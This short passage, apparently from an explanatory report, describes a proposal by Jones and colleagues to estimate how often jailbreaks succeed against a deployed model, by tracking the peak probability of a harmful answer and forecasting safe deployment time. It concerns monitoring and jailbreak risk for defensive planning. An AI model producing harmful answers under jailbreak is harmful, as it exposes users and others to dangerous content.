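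A developer deciding how much monitoring to do would still need to know how often jailbreaks are likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer to any real user's query, then forecasting how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. Fresh data would make the forecast less sensitive to changes in how people use the model, but it could still be wrong if an attacker suddenly found a much better technique.
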